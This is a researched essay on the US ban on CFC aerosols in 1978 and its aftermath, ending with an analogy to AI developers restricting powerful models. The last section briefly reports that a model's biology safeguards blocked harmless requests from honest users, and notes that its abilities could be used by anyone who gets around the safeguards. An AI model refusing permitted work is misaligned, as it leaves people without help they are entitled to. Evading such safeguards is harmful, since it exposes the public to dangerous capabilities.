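The rules allowed producers to make propellant for hair spray until December, but they would have had little reason to, because fillers had only until December 15 to use it. The EPA also presumed that its own ban covered any CFC propellant made after October 15 unless the producer could clearly show otherwise. Producers had to get signed statements from customers of how they intended to use the gas.

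The EPA considered relying on warning labels instead of a ban, but decided they would not be enough because anyone who kept using CFC sprays would expose the whole public to the risk. The FDA rejected a suggestion for a tax on similar grounds. It doubted that a tax would reduce sales enough, and thought it wrong to let people willing to pay more decide how much risk everyone else had to bear.

The ban also applied to nonessential CFC aerosols that American companies filled for export, because CFCs released abroad would damage the same ozone layer. But the companies could still export CFCs in bulk, and a foreign company could put them into sprays. The EPA thought such exports were small and said it might restrict them if they grew. One person asked the FDA to stop American companies' foreign subsidiaries from making or selling CFCs for aerosols, and the agency replied that it had no authority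 to do so.

### What counted as essential

To get an FDA exemption, a company had to show that no technically feasible alternative existed, and that its product provided a substantial health, environmental or other public benefit that it could not provide without CFCs. The product also had to release very little CFC, unless the consequences of banning it justified a larger release.

The FDA exempted certain asthma inhalers, nasal steroid sprays, contraceptive foams and an inhaled migraine drug, ergotamine tartrate. It added the migraine drug after a company showed that the inhaled form worked as fast as an injection and could help patients too nauseated to keep a tablet down.

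Most other requests failed. One company made a dry shampoo for people who could not wash their own hair, and submitted a survey in which registered nurses preferred it to the alternatives. The company argued that its mix of CFCs kept the starch evenly suspended. The FDA replied that other propellants and hand pumps could also deliver the starch. It also refused to exempt a hand lotion for dentists and a spray that lubricated food-processing machinery. In 1977 the agency had planned to exempt a spray for preserving cell samples, but it dropped the exemption because a pump or dropper worked well enough.

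The EPA's exemptions were mostly industrial. They included a device that warned miners of danger by releasing a foul smell, sprays that kept plastics from sticking to molds, some insecticides for aircraft and food-handling areas, and products the military needed. The EPA also exempted broad groups of sprays for electrical equipment and aircraft maintenance. It admitted that some of these might not be essential, but it did not yet know enough to tell which.

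Both rules covered only CFCs that pushed some other material out of a can. They did not cover cans containing only CFC, such as sprays that numbed sore muscles by chilling the skin. The agencies planned to deal with those products later, along with refrigerators, air conditioners and foam.

### Costs and savings

In 1977 the EPA estimated that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year during the first four years of the ban. Part of that loss would be the $58 million to $240 million a year that consumers might save, because a company receives 10 cents less when a shopper pays 10 cents less for deodorant.

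The savings also did not account for what people who liked CFC products would lose by giving up a better spray. The FDA recognized this loss in its final rule and gave $228 million as a crude measure of what consumers would have paid to keep the products. It expected the loss to shrink as substitutes improved.

The FDA estimated that the ban would eliminate about 1,700 jobs, mostly at companies that filled cans or made cans and valves. That was about 3 percent of the 53,000 aerosol jobs the industry had reported in 1975. Some small contract fillers might go out of business because they could not raise the money to convert their equipment to hydrocarbons. The agency doubted that a longer phaseout would save many of them.

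The FDA agreed with a trade association that most of the economic impact would fall on marketers, while the EPA thought marketers could switch products without significant cost. The FDA seems to have been thinking mainly of lost sales, and the EPA of the cost of changing products. SC Johnson's experience with polish and air freshener fits the EPA's view, but its abandonment of British antiperspirants, if the company's account is right, shows why the FDA was worried.

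### What the agencies said about voluntary switching

By March 1978 many companies had stopped using CFCs, and each side used this to support its position. CFC producers told the FDA that their sales for sprays had dropped by 40 percent in two or three years. They argued that the government could therefore wait longer without making the predicted damage worse.

Some argued for postponing the ban because companies had voluntarily cut back on CFC aerosols, or had at least lost sales. The FDA rejected this argument because the danger depended on world CFC production, which had not fallen markedly, and because the agency wanted to reduce the risk as much and as soon as possible.

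The agency also disagreed about who deserved credit for the decline. It acknowledged companies' efforts to convert but attributed most of the decline to public awareness and publicity about the ozone layer, which is consistent with the large share that came from lost sales. It called the consumer response "a strong indicator of public support" for the ban.

The switching also helped the agencies in more practical ways. Deodorant, antiperspirant and hair care companies were already running large advertising campaigns for hydrocarbon sprays and propellant-free products, which the FDA cited as evidence that alternatives existed. The FDA also noted that despite the 40 percent drop, no one had reported shortages of non-aerosol products in stores. That weakened industry's warning of a shortage of hand pumps, of which manufacturers could then make only about 300 million a year.

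The EPA made the strongest statement about voluntary switching. It wrote that the share of aerosol products containing CFCs had fallen from 50 percent five years earlier to an estimated 20 percent, and that the ban would therefore have a much smaller economic impact than if it had taken effect sooner.

The EPA's 20 percent figure is hard to believe for 1977, when American companies filled 2.15 billion cans. A fifth of those would be 430 million, and each would have needed about 11 ounces of CFC, roughly twice the amount in a typical CFC can, to account for the 300 million pounds that sprays released that year. Perhaps many companies switched in the winter before the final rules, or the estimate was too low. The agency was probably right that the ban had become cheaper, but the 20 percent figure understates the remaining task.

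Neither agency seems to have mentioned SC Johnson in explaining its rule. The FDA had good reason to use other examples, because it needed to show that companies could replace CFCs in deodorants and hair sprays, and SC Johnson's success with furniture polish was weak evidence of that.

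## Whether SC Johnson's move brought the ban forward

Andersen and colleagues, who took part in the later international effort to replace CFCs, make the strongest claim for SC Johnson's influence. They wrote in 2018 that boycotts and local bans on CFC sprays gained ground once SC Johnson, followed by Mennen and Gillette, "broke with their industry," and that these companies' advertising against CFCs led almost all of their American competitors to switch before the 1978 ban.

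This claim overstates how much the market had changed, since aerosols still released about 300 million pounds of CFCs in 1977. It is also about the market rather than the ban, and companies could have changed the market without making the government act any sooner.

Stephen Andersen, the lead author, has since given consumers more of the credit. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues write in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) that boycotts "motivated" the United States, and then Canada, Sweden and several other countries, to ban or restrict CFC sprays. *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), from Andersen's institute, IGSD, similarly credits the boycotts with bringing substitutes to market quickly.

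SC Johnson may have been responding to shoppers and still have influenced other companies. But if shoppers were the main force, another company would probably have offered them CFC-free aerosols before long.

### Other explanations for the ban

Most scholars who have written about the ban don't cite SC Johnson as a cause. The law professor Robert Rabin, who had recently spent a year at the EPA, wrote in *Ozone Depletion Revisited* that the government relied heavily on the National Academy of Sciences to confirm the ozone theory and assess the harm. The agencies gave the same reason at the time. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced the proposed phaseout, it said that all three agencies had committed themselves in response to the Academy's September 1976 report.

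The Academy's report can't be the whole explanation, because it had advised waiting up to two years. Britain used the same report to justify waiting. The minister Denis Howell told Parliament that the Academy's call for more research "accords closely with our own position" (Hansard, 1976).

Cost may explain the difference. In *International Regime Formation*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Rowlands argues that governments regulate when they think the cost is tolerable. The Academy made the likely benefits of a ban look larger, and substitutes for CFCs in sprays were already available. Banning CFCs only in sprays was also much cheaper than banning nearly all uses, which a Commerce Department study had warned could affect more than 466,000 jobs in refrigeration alone. Rowlands thinks American officials also wanted to be seen acting.

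Rowlands attributes the rapid development of substitutes to changing public habits and the recession. His theory has seven factors that make international agreements possible or speed them up, and voluntary restraint by companies is not one of them.

*The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* (Morrisette, 1989) emphasizes three reasons for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the later international treaty on CFCs: scientific knowledge, public fear of skin cancer and acceptable substitutes. These do not directly explain the US aerosol ban, but all three were present in the United States by 1976.

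Gill's explanation gives more weight to consumers and state governments. Public anger led Oregon to ban CFC sprays and 13 other states to consider bills that would ban, restrict or study CFCs. DuPont and other companies then decided that a single federal rule would be cheaper than different state laws. This explanation is plausible, but it overstates how willing the producers were to accept federal regulation, because in 1976 they were still asking Congress to require the government to find probable harm before restricting CFCs.

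The political scientist Peter Haas, whom Rowlands quotes, thought that public sentiment and campaign groups had "little impact on the adoption of CFC controls" and mostly reinforced rules that governments had already introduced. He was writing about CFC controls in general, but in the United States, people began giving up sprays about two years before the agencies proposed a ban, and NRDC petitioned for one in November 1974.

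### The order of events

The federal process was well under way before SC Johnson acted. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere began work in January 1975. Its report and Oregon's ban came in June, the same month as SC Johnson's announcement. Drafting a federal report or passing a state law takes months, so the company is very unlikely to have caused either.

The task force had also suggested that federal restrictions be in place by January 1978 unless the Academy found otherwise. The first deadlines fell in October and December 1978, 9 to 11 months later than this schedule, which officials had set independently of SC Johnson.

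The ban came later than the government had planned, so SC Johnson did not make the government act sooner than planned. The company may still have affected the date, since the ban might have slipped even further without it.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulated SC Johnson's main products, had the first opportunity to respond. About three weeks after the company's announcement, the Commission rejected NRDC's petition by 3 votes to 2. SC Johnson's example was evidently not enough to win NRDC the one additional vote it needed.

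The vote came just three weeks after SC Johnson acted, which left little time for its example to influence anyone, so the vote is only modest evidence against the company's importance. But the Commission's next decision fits the timing of the Academy's report much better than that of SC Johnson's move. The Commission granted the petition in November 1976, about two months after the report and 17 months after the company acted.

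SC Johnson could still have contributed to the agencies' decisions to act earlier than the Academy thought necessary and to refuse industry's requests for later deadlines. It could have done so by proving that substitutes worked, dividing the industry's lobby, informing shoppers or making regulation cheaper.

### Proof that substitutes worked

SC Johnson's switch does not seem to have provided important technical proof. There is no sign that regulators cited its products or that other companies copied its formulas. The FDA instead pointed to advertisements for deodorants and hair products without CFCs.

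Regulators did not need SC Johnson to show them that hydrocarbons worked in household sprays. Companies had used them for about twenty years, and the task force had already reported that an unnamed major producer had switched nearly all of its range to them. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner's study of how companies shaped the later ozone treaties, gives aerosols as an example of a use with low technical barriers to replacing CFCs.

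SC Johnson also had very little left to convert. According to a New Scientist report of July 3, 1975, cited by Rowlands, the change affected less than 5 percent of the company's American aerosol business. That is well below the one can in ten expected from industry averages, which makes SC Johnson a better match for the task force's unnamed producer.

The direct effect on emissions was small too. If SC Johnson had filled a fifth of all American non-food aerosols, which is surely too many, and 5 percent of its cans had each contained as much CFC as an average personal spray, the switch would have eliminated about 10 million pounds of CFCs a year, or 2 percent of what American aerosols released in 1973. Any large effect must therefore have come through the company's influence on others.

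### A split in the industry

By publicly breaking with other manufacturers, SC Johnson could have made it harder for the industry to argue against regulation. The best evidence of this would be testimony by the company in favor of a ban, or a record of an official or lobbyist treating its decision as a reason to support one.

On July 31, 1975, Joyce Butler, a Labour member of the British Parliament, did use this argument in calling for CFC sprays to be phased out. According to Hansard (1975), she told the House of Commons that many aerosol companies were American-based and would probably drop CFCs in the United States, "as one firm has already done." She wanted regulations to make them do the same in Britain. Butler did not name the firm, but it was almost certainly SC Johnson.

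Howell, answering for the government, called a ban premature. He said substitutes were hard to find, especially for cosmetic and medical products, and warned of the effects on Britain's trade and aerosol industry. SC Johnson's example had come up in a legislature within six weeks and given a supporter of a ban a good argument, but it did not persuade Howell.

There is no sign that Sam Johnson ever asked for a ban. In his advertisements, he told shoppers they could trust his company's cans. He also described the science as uncertain, which was much closer to DuPont's position than to NRDC's. He may have preferred to leave the decision to other companies and their customers. A ban would also have removed his label's advantage, since every ordinary household spray would then have been free of CFCs.

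His company therefore broke with the industry over what to sell, but apparently not over what the law should be. Falkner dates the end of the united corporate front against international CFC restrictions to 1986, when DuPont came out in favor of limiting the growth of emissions. Although that was a different political fight, DuPont broke with the lobby over the law itself by telling governments that it would support a rule.

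Other companies' announcements are better evidence of SC Johnson's influence. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues include a timeline in which Bristol-Myers, Mennen and the paint maker Sherwin-Williams said in July 1975 that they would phase out CFCs. Bristol-Myers and Mennen sold deodorants, which released far more CFCs than furniture polish did. If they were following SC Johnson, its withdrawal led to much larger cuts in CFC use than its own.

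SC Johnson's announcement probably encouraged the three companies to make a public promise sooner than they otherwise would have, but they were probably already considering replacing CFCs. They had just seen a federal task force propose restrictions and Oregon pass a ban, and they are unlikely to have worked out how to replace CFCs in a few weeks. A company release carried by CSRwire called SC Johnson's decision "a wake up call for the industry," which might be a fair description of July 1975, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

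### Information for shoppers

SC Johnson used advertisements and labels to tell people that some sprays contained CFCs and others did not. Finding out whether this changed what they bought would require monthly sales figures by brand or a survey of whether shoppers had noticed the label, but neither seems to exist.

SC Johnson can't have started the public reaction against CFCs, because people had already heard about the danger. In February 1975, four months before the company's announcement, the popular television comedy *All in the Family* aired an episode about CFCs destroying the ozone layer. Sales of spray cans had been falling since the previous year. But the company could have helped people direct their reaction at the products that contained CFCs.

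In August, according to the same timeline, makers of CFC-free sprays began campaigns against CFCs. These probably had more effect than one company's label could, because they gave shoppers a reason to reject competitors' products and kept the issue in public view after the June headlines. It is hard to say whether there would have been as many campaigns without SC Johnson, because any company with a CFC-free product and falling sales had a good reason to advertise the difference.

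The advertising might also have affected what kind of ban people wanted. SC Johnson was telling the public that only CFCs were the problem, which would have helped anyone arguing against a ban on all aerosols, such as the one proposed in Nevada. But NRDC's petition and Oregon's law were already limited to CFCs, so the distinction between CFC aerosols and other aerosols did not depend on the company.

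Public opinion had some influence on the agencies, and SC Johnson generated a small part of the publicity that shaped it. But the company's advertising also reassured people who might otherwise have given up sprays altogether, so it may have reduced the public alarm that was pushing the agencies to act.

### A cheaper ban

Voluntary switching's best-documented benefit was lower costs, which the EPA acknowledged in its final rule. Rowlands quotes New Scientist, which judged in March 1978 that the CFC industry had received "due warning" and had already converted many of its aerosols. He also cites an earlier New Scientist estimate that only 29 percent of aerosol products contained CFCs by May 1977, slightly below the federal estimate of a third to a half.

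The agencies' cost estimates do not separate SC Johnson's contribution from that of other companies. Its own switch away from CFCs could have made only a tiny difference. Most of the reduction in CFC use came from companies that sold hair spray and deodorant, and from customers who stopped buying those products. SC Johnson deserves credit only to the extent that it persuaded those companies to switch.

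Voluntary cuts can also weaken the case for a law. The FDA rejected this argument from CFC producers, but it may have been more persuasive in other countries. In December 1977, the month Sweden decided to ban CFC sprays, the West German and Swiss aerosol associations agreed to cut CFC use by 30 percent from its 1976 level by 1979. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues do not list either country among those that banned the sprays in the 1970s.

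If American companies had made a similar joint promise in 1976, the agencies might have been tempted to accept it. SC Johnson, Mennen and others decided separately, which made a ban cheaper but gave officials no collective agreement to adopt instead.

### Sweden, Canada, Britain and New Zealand

The pattern in other countries where SC Johnson dropped CFCs gives little support to the idea that its withdrawal was important to the American ban. If it was, one might expect similar bans in those countries.

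| Country | SC Johnson's action in 1975 | National ban on CFC sprays |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Stopped using CFCs in June | Final rules in March 1978 |
| Sweden | Unclear | Decided December 1977, effective 1979 |
| Canada | Unclear | By 1980 |
| Britain | Not part of the June change | None in the 1970s |
| New Zealand | Removing CFCs from all but one product by September | 1988 |

The clearest case is New Zealand, where The Press reported the subsidiary's withdrawal in September 1975 but Rowlands dates the ban to 1988, the year after the Montreal Protocol. The company's public withdrawal was not enough to produce an early ban there. But New Zealand is small and its spray cans had little effect on the ozone layer, so its government had less reason to hurry than the American one.

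SC Johnson did not set the same public example in Britain in June 1975 as it did in the United States, so the lack of a British ban does not show that its example had no effect. The company says on its website that it was the first to ban CFCs from its aerosols "worldwide", but New Scientist reported in July 1975 that the change did not apply to Britain, where products with CFCs made up 20 percent of the company's aerosol business. Butler's speech fits that report, since she was asking for a law to make American companies do in Britain what they were doing at home. SC Johnson may have stopped using CFCs in Britain later, as it says it gave up antiperspirants there.

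Of the two countries, SC Johnson stopped using CFCs first in the United States, where it used them less. American officials, too, could ban CFC sprays fairly cheaply because hydrocarbons were already common and many customers had turned against CFCs. The same conditions could have led to both decisions, even if neither influenced the other.

The British government had several other reasons to hold back. In 1975 about 70 percent of British aerosols used CFCs, according to Hansard, compared with 50 to 60 percent in the United States. Aerosols made up 73 percent of sales of the two main CFCs in the European Economic Community in 1976, but only 48 percent in the United States. British CFC exports were worth £70 million in 1975. Scientists had also investigated the exhaust from Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, as a threat to the ozone layer, and officials in both countries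 suspected that American concern about ozone was partly an attempt to damage the aircraft.

British consumers were also less worried, and Gill thinks weak environmental campaigns were the main reason for the muted response across Europe. Britain and the United States differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of SC Johnson's example.

A country could ban CFC sprays without being SC Johnson's home market or having a chemical company as large as DuPont, as Sweden and Canada did. Sweden decided on its ban three months before the American rules were final. SC Johnson has no role in any account of either ban, though it may have sold CFC-free sprays in both countries.

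The Swedish and Canadian bans were not independent tests, however, because Sweden acted seven months after the United States published its proposals, and Canadians saw much of the same news as Americans. If SC Johnson helped cause the American ban, it could have indirectly helped cause theirs. Both governments also had less to lose than Britain's. Canada made only about 2.5 percent of the world's CFCs in 1974, and Rowlands did not count Sweden as a major producer or consumer.

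### What would probably have happened anyway

If SC Johnson had bought no advertisements in June 1975 and had kept CFCs in the last few percent of its American cans that contained them, NRDC's petition would still have been before the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the task force would still have recommended restrictions by January 1978. Oregon would have had its ban, and New York would probably have passed its labeling law that August. The Academy would have confirmed the danger in September 1976, since its conclusions depended on chemistry.

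Without SC Johnson's move, other companies would still have had good reasons to switch from CFCs. Hydrocarbons were cheaper, aerosol sales were falling, and laws were on the way. Bristol-Myers and Mennen might have waited a few more weeks or months to make their promises. Gillette would probably have introduced its pumps in 1976 anyway.

Without SC Johnson's withdrawal, the agencies would therefore have had nearly the same evidence and public support in the autumn of 1976, and would almost certainly still have decided to ban CFC sprays. The company's example would have made the difference only if it had persuaded several much larger users of CFCs that were otherwise determined to resist, and there is no evidence that it did.

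The effect on the date is harder to judge. Some companies asked the government to move the final deadlines to December 1980, two years after fillers had to stop using CFCs. If every brand had kept using CFCs, the FDA could not have pointed to so many alternatives on sale, and it might have granted at least part of the delay. All the voluntary switching together therefore probably brought the deadlines forward by two years at most. Most of that switching would probably have happened without SC Johnson, so the company's own move most likely had no effect on the date, or brought it forward by a few months at most.

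SC Johnson's move probably made the ban a little easier. If it led even a few deodorant companies to commit earlier to dropping CFCs, those companies would have had more time to change their formulas and less reason to fight the final rules. SC Johnson would deserve more credit if Mennen or Bristol-Myers had written in a document that SC Johnson's announcement was a reason for its own.

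## CFC use after the aerosol ban, up to the Montreal Protocol

EPA estimated that the 1978 ban cut CFC use in American aerosols by about 95 percent, eliminating nearly half of the country's total CFC consumption. Growth in refrigeration, foam and solvents then made up for the entire reduction, and by 1985 the United States was using more CFCs than before the ozone warning. Both findings appear in EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), a later rule on products that the ban had missed.

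### What the ban removed

The 95 percent figure gives the ban too much credit. Sprays accounted for a little over half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s, so a 95 percent cut would remove nearly half the total only if EPA was measuring from then. But by 1977 aerosol emissions were already down to about 300 million pounds. A 95 percent cut from the 1973 level of 511 million would leave about 25 million. More than two-fifths of the decline therefore came before the final rules, and the ban can claim roughly the other 275 million pounds a year. (Even this split is uncertain, because some companies switched early to prepare for the ban.)

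That 275 million pounds was about 16 percent of the world's 1973 output of the two main CFCs, outside the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The whole decline since 1973 was about 29 percent. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other American producers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the ban, a share between those two figures.

A few CFC products remained on the market after the aerosol ban. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) notes that companies could still use CFCs in sprays as solvents or active ingredients. In January 1993 the agency banned CFC-powered party streamers and noise horns, but it let makers of bear-repellent pepper spray keep using one CFC.

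### Why total use rose again

Refrigeration had no substitute as cheap as the hydrocarbons that replaced CFCs in spray cans. By the late 1970s DuPont had identified several possible replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the replacements "could never hope to compete" while CFCs remained available. The company eventually expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12.

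Each CFC substitute required hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, and no chemical company would spend that much to make a gas that nobody had to buy. A refrigerator company that wanted to follow SC Johnson's example in 1980 would therefore have had no substitute refrigerant to use. The price alone need not have stopped it, because CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

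The ban may have encouraged some of the growth. With American producers' factories underused, CFC prices rose no faster than inflation for over a decade, and DuPont gave large customers substantial discounts. Foam makers in particular had little reason to use less CFC. The effect on refrigerator sales, however, was probably tiny.

European producers, including Britain's ICI and France's Atochem, meanwhile kept selling CFCs for sprays. They probably picked up few of the sales that American producers had lost, because CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price and companies made them near their customers.

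EPA put the American share of world CFC consumption at 29 percent in 1985, compared with about half of world production in 1973. If American use was back to its 1973 level of around 850 million pounds, world consumption would have been about 2.9 billion pounds, about 70 percent above 1973 output. That estimate is probably too high. EPA did not say which year it meant by "pre-1974 levels," and its later total probably included countries and compounds that the earlier one left out. Still, world use had clearly grown. DuPont's scientists, using industry production reports, also found that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the American decline in aerosols. They expected use to keep growing by several percent a year.

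The ban still helped, since most of this growth would have happened without it. If American sprays had kept releasing CFCs at the 1977 rate, they would have added about 2.5 billion more pounds between 1979 and 1987. That is about a year and a half of world output at the 1973 rate, and much of it would still have been in the air decades later.

### The 1980 proposal

In 1980 EPA proposed to extend its rules from aerosols to other uses of CFCs, and eventually to ban the chemicals altogether. The National Academy of Sciences had just raised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to 16 percent.

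DuPont responded by helping to organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought CFC producers together with companies that used the chemicals. Producers had lost the support of some user companies in the aerosol fight, when SC Johnson, Gillette and others found they could do without CFCs. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners still needed CFCs, so they had good reason to side with DuPont. Even so, Falkner writes that most user industries took no active part in the ozone controversy until after 1987.

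Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the proposal's opponents needed a lobby. The press and public had lost interest once CFCs were gone from spray cans. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little sympathy for more regulation. The Academy's 1982 and 1983 reports lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent.

The agencies wrote their final rules for the aerosol ban in 1978, when the newest models predicted ozone losses of more than 10 percent. By 1983 the estimates were lower, though the chemistry of the atmosphere had not changed, and officials making the same decision would have had a much weaker case.

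DuPont stopped funding research on CFC substitutes after spending about $70 million on it in the second half of the 1970s. The company said market conditions had forced the decision. That was hard to dispute, because CFCs were cheap, legal and apparently less harmful than feared, which left DuPont with no customers for a replacement.

### From the ozone hole to Montreal

A 1985 British report of an ozone hole over Antarctica ended the lull. Scientists had expected the ozone layer to thin slowly over many decades, and their models had not predicted the speed or size of the loss. They disagreed at first about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process was responsible. But people found a hole much easier to picture, and more frightening, than a gradual decline.

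In the spring of 1986, environmental groups called for immediate cuts. EPA officials said that only an 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Lee Thomas, the agency's new head, said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the evidence. They used models and assumptions like those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, and added the growth in CFC production that DuPont now expected. Nearly every scenario produced a significant loss of ozone. They concluded that the world should hold CFC production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

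DuPont announced in September 1986 that it supported international limits, after its officials had worked to win over the Alliance and waited for it to announce its change of position first. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted limits, but only ones loose enough to let production keep growing.

The industry also conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years. This made a much stronger treaty practical, and the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They tightened it twice in the next five years:

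| Agreement | Limits on the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, then a cut to 50 percent by 1998 |
| London, June 1990 | Complete phaseout by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Cut to 25 percent of 1986 levels in 1994, then a phaseout by 1996 except for essential uses |

DuPont supported the 1987 treaty but still said publicly that the science justified a limit on production, not an immediate cut. It would have preferred 20 to 30 years to switch to substitutes, while the EPA wanted a complete phaseout within 10 years.

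The evidence against CFCs grew stronger almost as soon as diplomats had signed the Montreal Protocol. Research aircraft over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, strong evidence that chlorine was causing the ozone hole. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont reduce production, and in less than a week the company announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

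### Profit or science

DuPont said science had driven the decision. Dwight Bedsole, a company official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Heckert, the chairman at the time, said that when hard evidence appeared, "we didn't hesitate to act."

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's economic interests strongly influenced its support for international limits on CFCs. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, partly because the aerosol market had collapsed. Substitutes would be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete and prices could be much higher. DuPont had the research staff and a head start. But customers would pay those prices only if governments took the cheap CFCs off the market, and a treaty would apply the same rule to DuPont's foreign competitors. In 1988, according to the same study, a DuPont vice-president also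 argued for moving quickly so that DuPont would get most of the public credit.

The profit motive explains well why DuPont wanted a treaty rather than merely accepting one, but it explains the timing less well. CFCs had already been a poor business for years when DuPont fought EPA's 1980 proposal and gave up its research. One reason for the difference is that the 1980 rule would have applied only in the United States, leaving European producers free to carry on. The threat of regulation had also grown by 1986, and Steed and the director of the Alliance both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. Maxwell and Briscoe include that threat and the shock of the ozone hole in their explanation, so they do not claim that DuPont acted for profit alone. They also don't quote any internal document that gives profit as the reason.

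DuPont's own account explains its 1988 decision better than its 1986 one. Bedsole may well have been right that nobody talked about money that week in 1988, because the company had settled its commercial direction two years earlier. But the 1986 decision came before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole. DuPont based it on model predictions of future ozone loss, the kind of evidence it had called insufficient in 1975. Although the models had improved and a cap on production was a milder step than a ban, the company accepted weaker proof once it had substitutes for CFCs to sell.

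Afterward DuPont followed both the science and its commercial interests. According to Falkner, it spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. It planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone but still contain chlorine, and it argued against early limits on them. In 1991 it urged EPA to speed up the CFC phaseout. The profits were less certain than DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed CFC sales and restricted HCFCs, and electronics companies, which had used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning the boards altogether.

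### Whether the aerosol ban helped the treaty

The best argument that the ban delayed a wider agreement is that it removed CFCs from the products people noticed. Shoppers could boycott hair spray, but few knew what was in sofa cushion foam. Maxwell and Briscoe's account of fading attention fits this argument. But the 1980 proposal would probably have failed even if the public had stayed interested, given the new administration and the Academy's lower estimates.

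The ban proved that a large country could give up CFC sprays without much trouble. This evidence was of little use for refrigerators, for which the industry's five-year estimate mattered far more, but it was more useful in Europe. If aerosols' share of European CFC sales was still near the 1976 figure of almost three-quarters, European countries could make the treaty's 50 percent cut largely by switching their sprays to methods that American companies had tested for years. American companies had already made this easy cut, but it did not count toward the treaty's target because reductions were measured from 1986.

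The ban also unintentionally gave DuPont less reason to defend CFCs, by shrinking the company's largest market and holding down its prices. The controversy of the 1970s had also pushed DuPont to research substitutes, work that it revived in 1986. If Maxwell and Briscoe are right about DuPont's motives, the fight over spray cans made DuPont, the most powerful opponent of regulation, easier to persuade a decade later.

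By 1985, the rise in total CFC use had shown that banning one product in a few countries could do little. EPA concluded that other nations could quickly offset such cuts, and that protecting the ozone layer required an international approach. The aerosol ban therefore probably helped the Montreal Protocol more than it delayed it, but the discovery of the ozone hole influenced the treaty more than the ban did.

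### The ozone layer now

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office for the treaty. The gases already released are leaving the air slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole appeared.

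In the 2022 scientific assessment, the last full one, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 across most of the world. According to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, they expected the same recovery by about 2045 in the Arctic and 2066 in the Antarctic.

The ozone hole still varies greatly with the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong winds around Antarctica kept a wide area cold enough for ozone destruction. It averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, said it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak (NOAA 2026).

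A gap in the Montreal Protocol may slow the ozone layer's recovery. Companies can still make ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that industrial emissions are now delaying the recovery. *Repair delayed* (2026), in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, estimates that these emissions and damage from space debris could together delay full recovery by up to a decade, toward the 2070s. The dates may change again with the full report of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), due at the end of the year.

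## What the case suggests about restraint by a single AI developer

SC Johnson went on selling furniture polish after it gave up CFCs in the United States. An AI developer that holds back may have much less left to sell, depending on whether it limits who may use its strongest model, keeps a dangerous discovery secret, or develops new models more slowly. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, provided examples of each approach.

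### Restricting who can use a model

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave a handful of organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later, Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards to stop ordinary programmers from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Fable 5 was identical to the restricted Mythos 5 except for the limits on its users.

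Anthropic repeated the arrangement in November. It put one underlying model on general sale as Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards, and offered it as Mythos 5.2 to approved organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

Selling Fable 5.2 with safeguards is the closest AI equivalent to changing the propellant. Most customers want help with code or office work, not hacking, so Anthropic could withhold the dangerous abilities and still sell to them. But Fable 5.2 still has the abilities of Mythos 5.2 behind its safeguards, whereas a can filled with butane contains no CFCs. Someone who gets around the safeguards or steals the model could use those abilities, so Anthropic has to keep defending the product after selling it.

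The safeguards also make the product worse for some honest customers. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page, links to an earlier update that substantially reduced how often Fable 5's biology safeguards blocked harmless requests. A biologist whose harmless requests keep getting blocked is in much the same position as a deodorant buyer in 1975 who wanted a dry mist and got a wet one, and may try a competitor.

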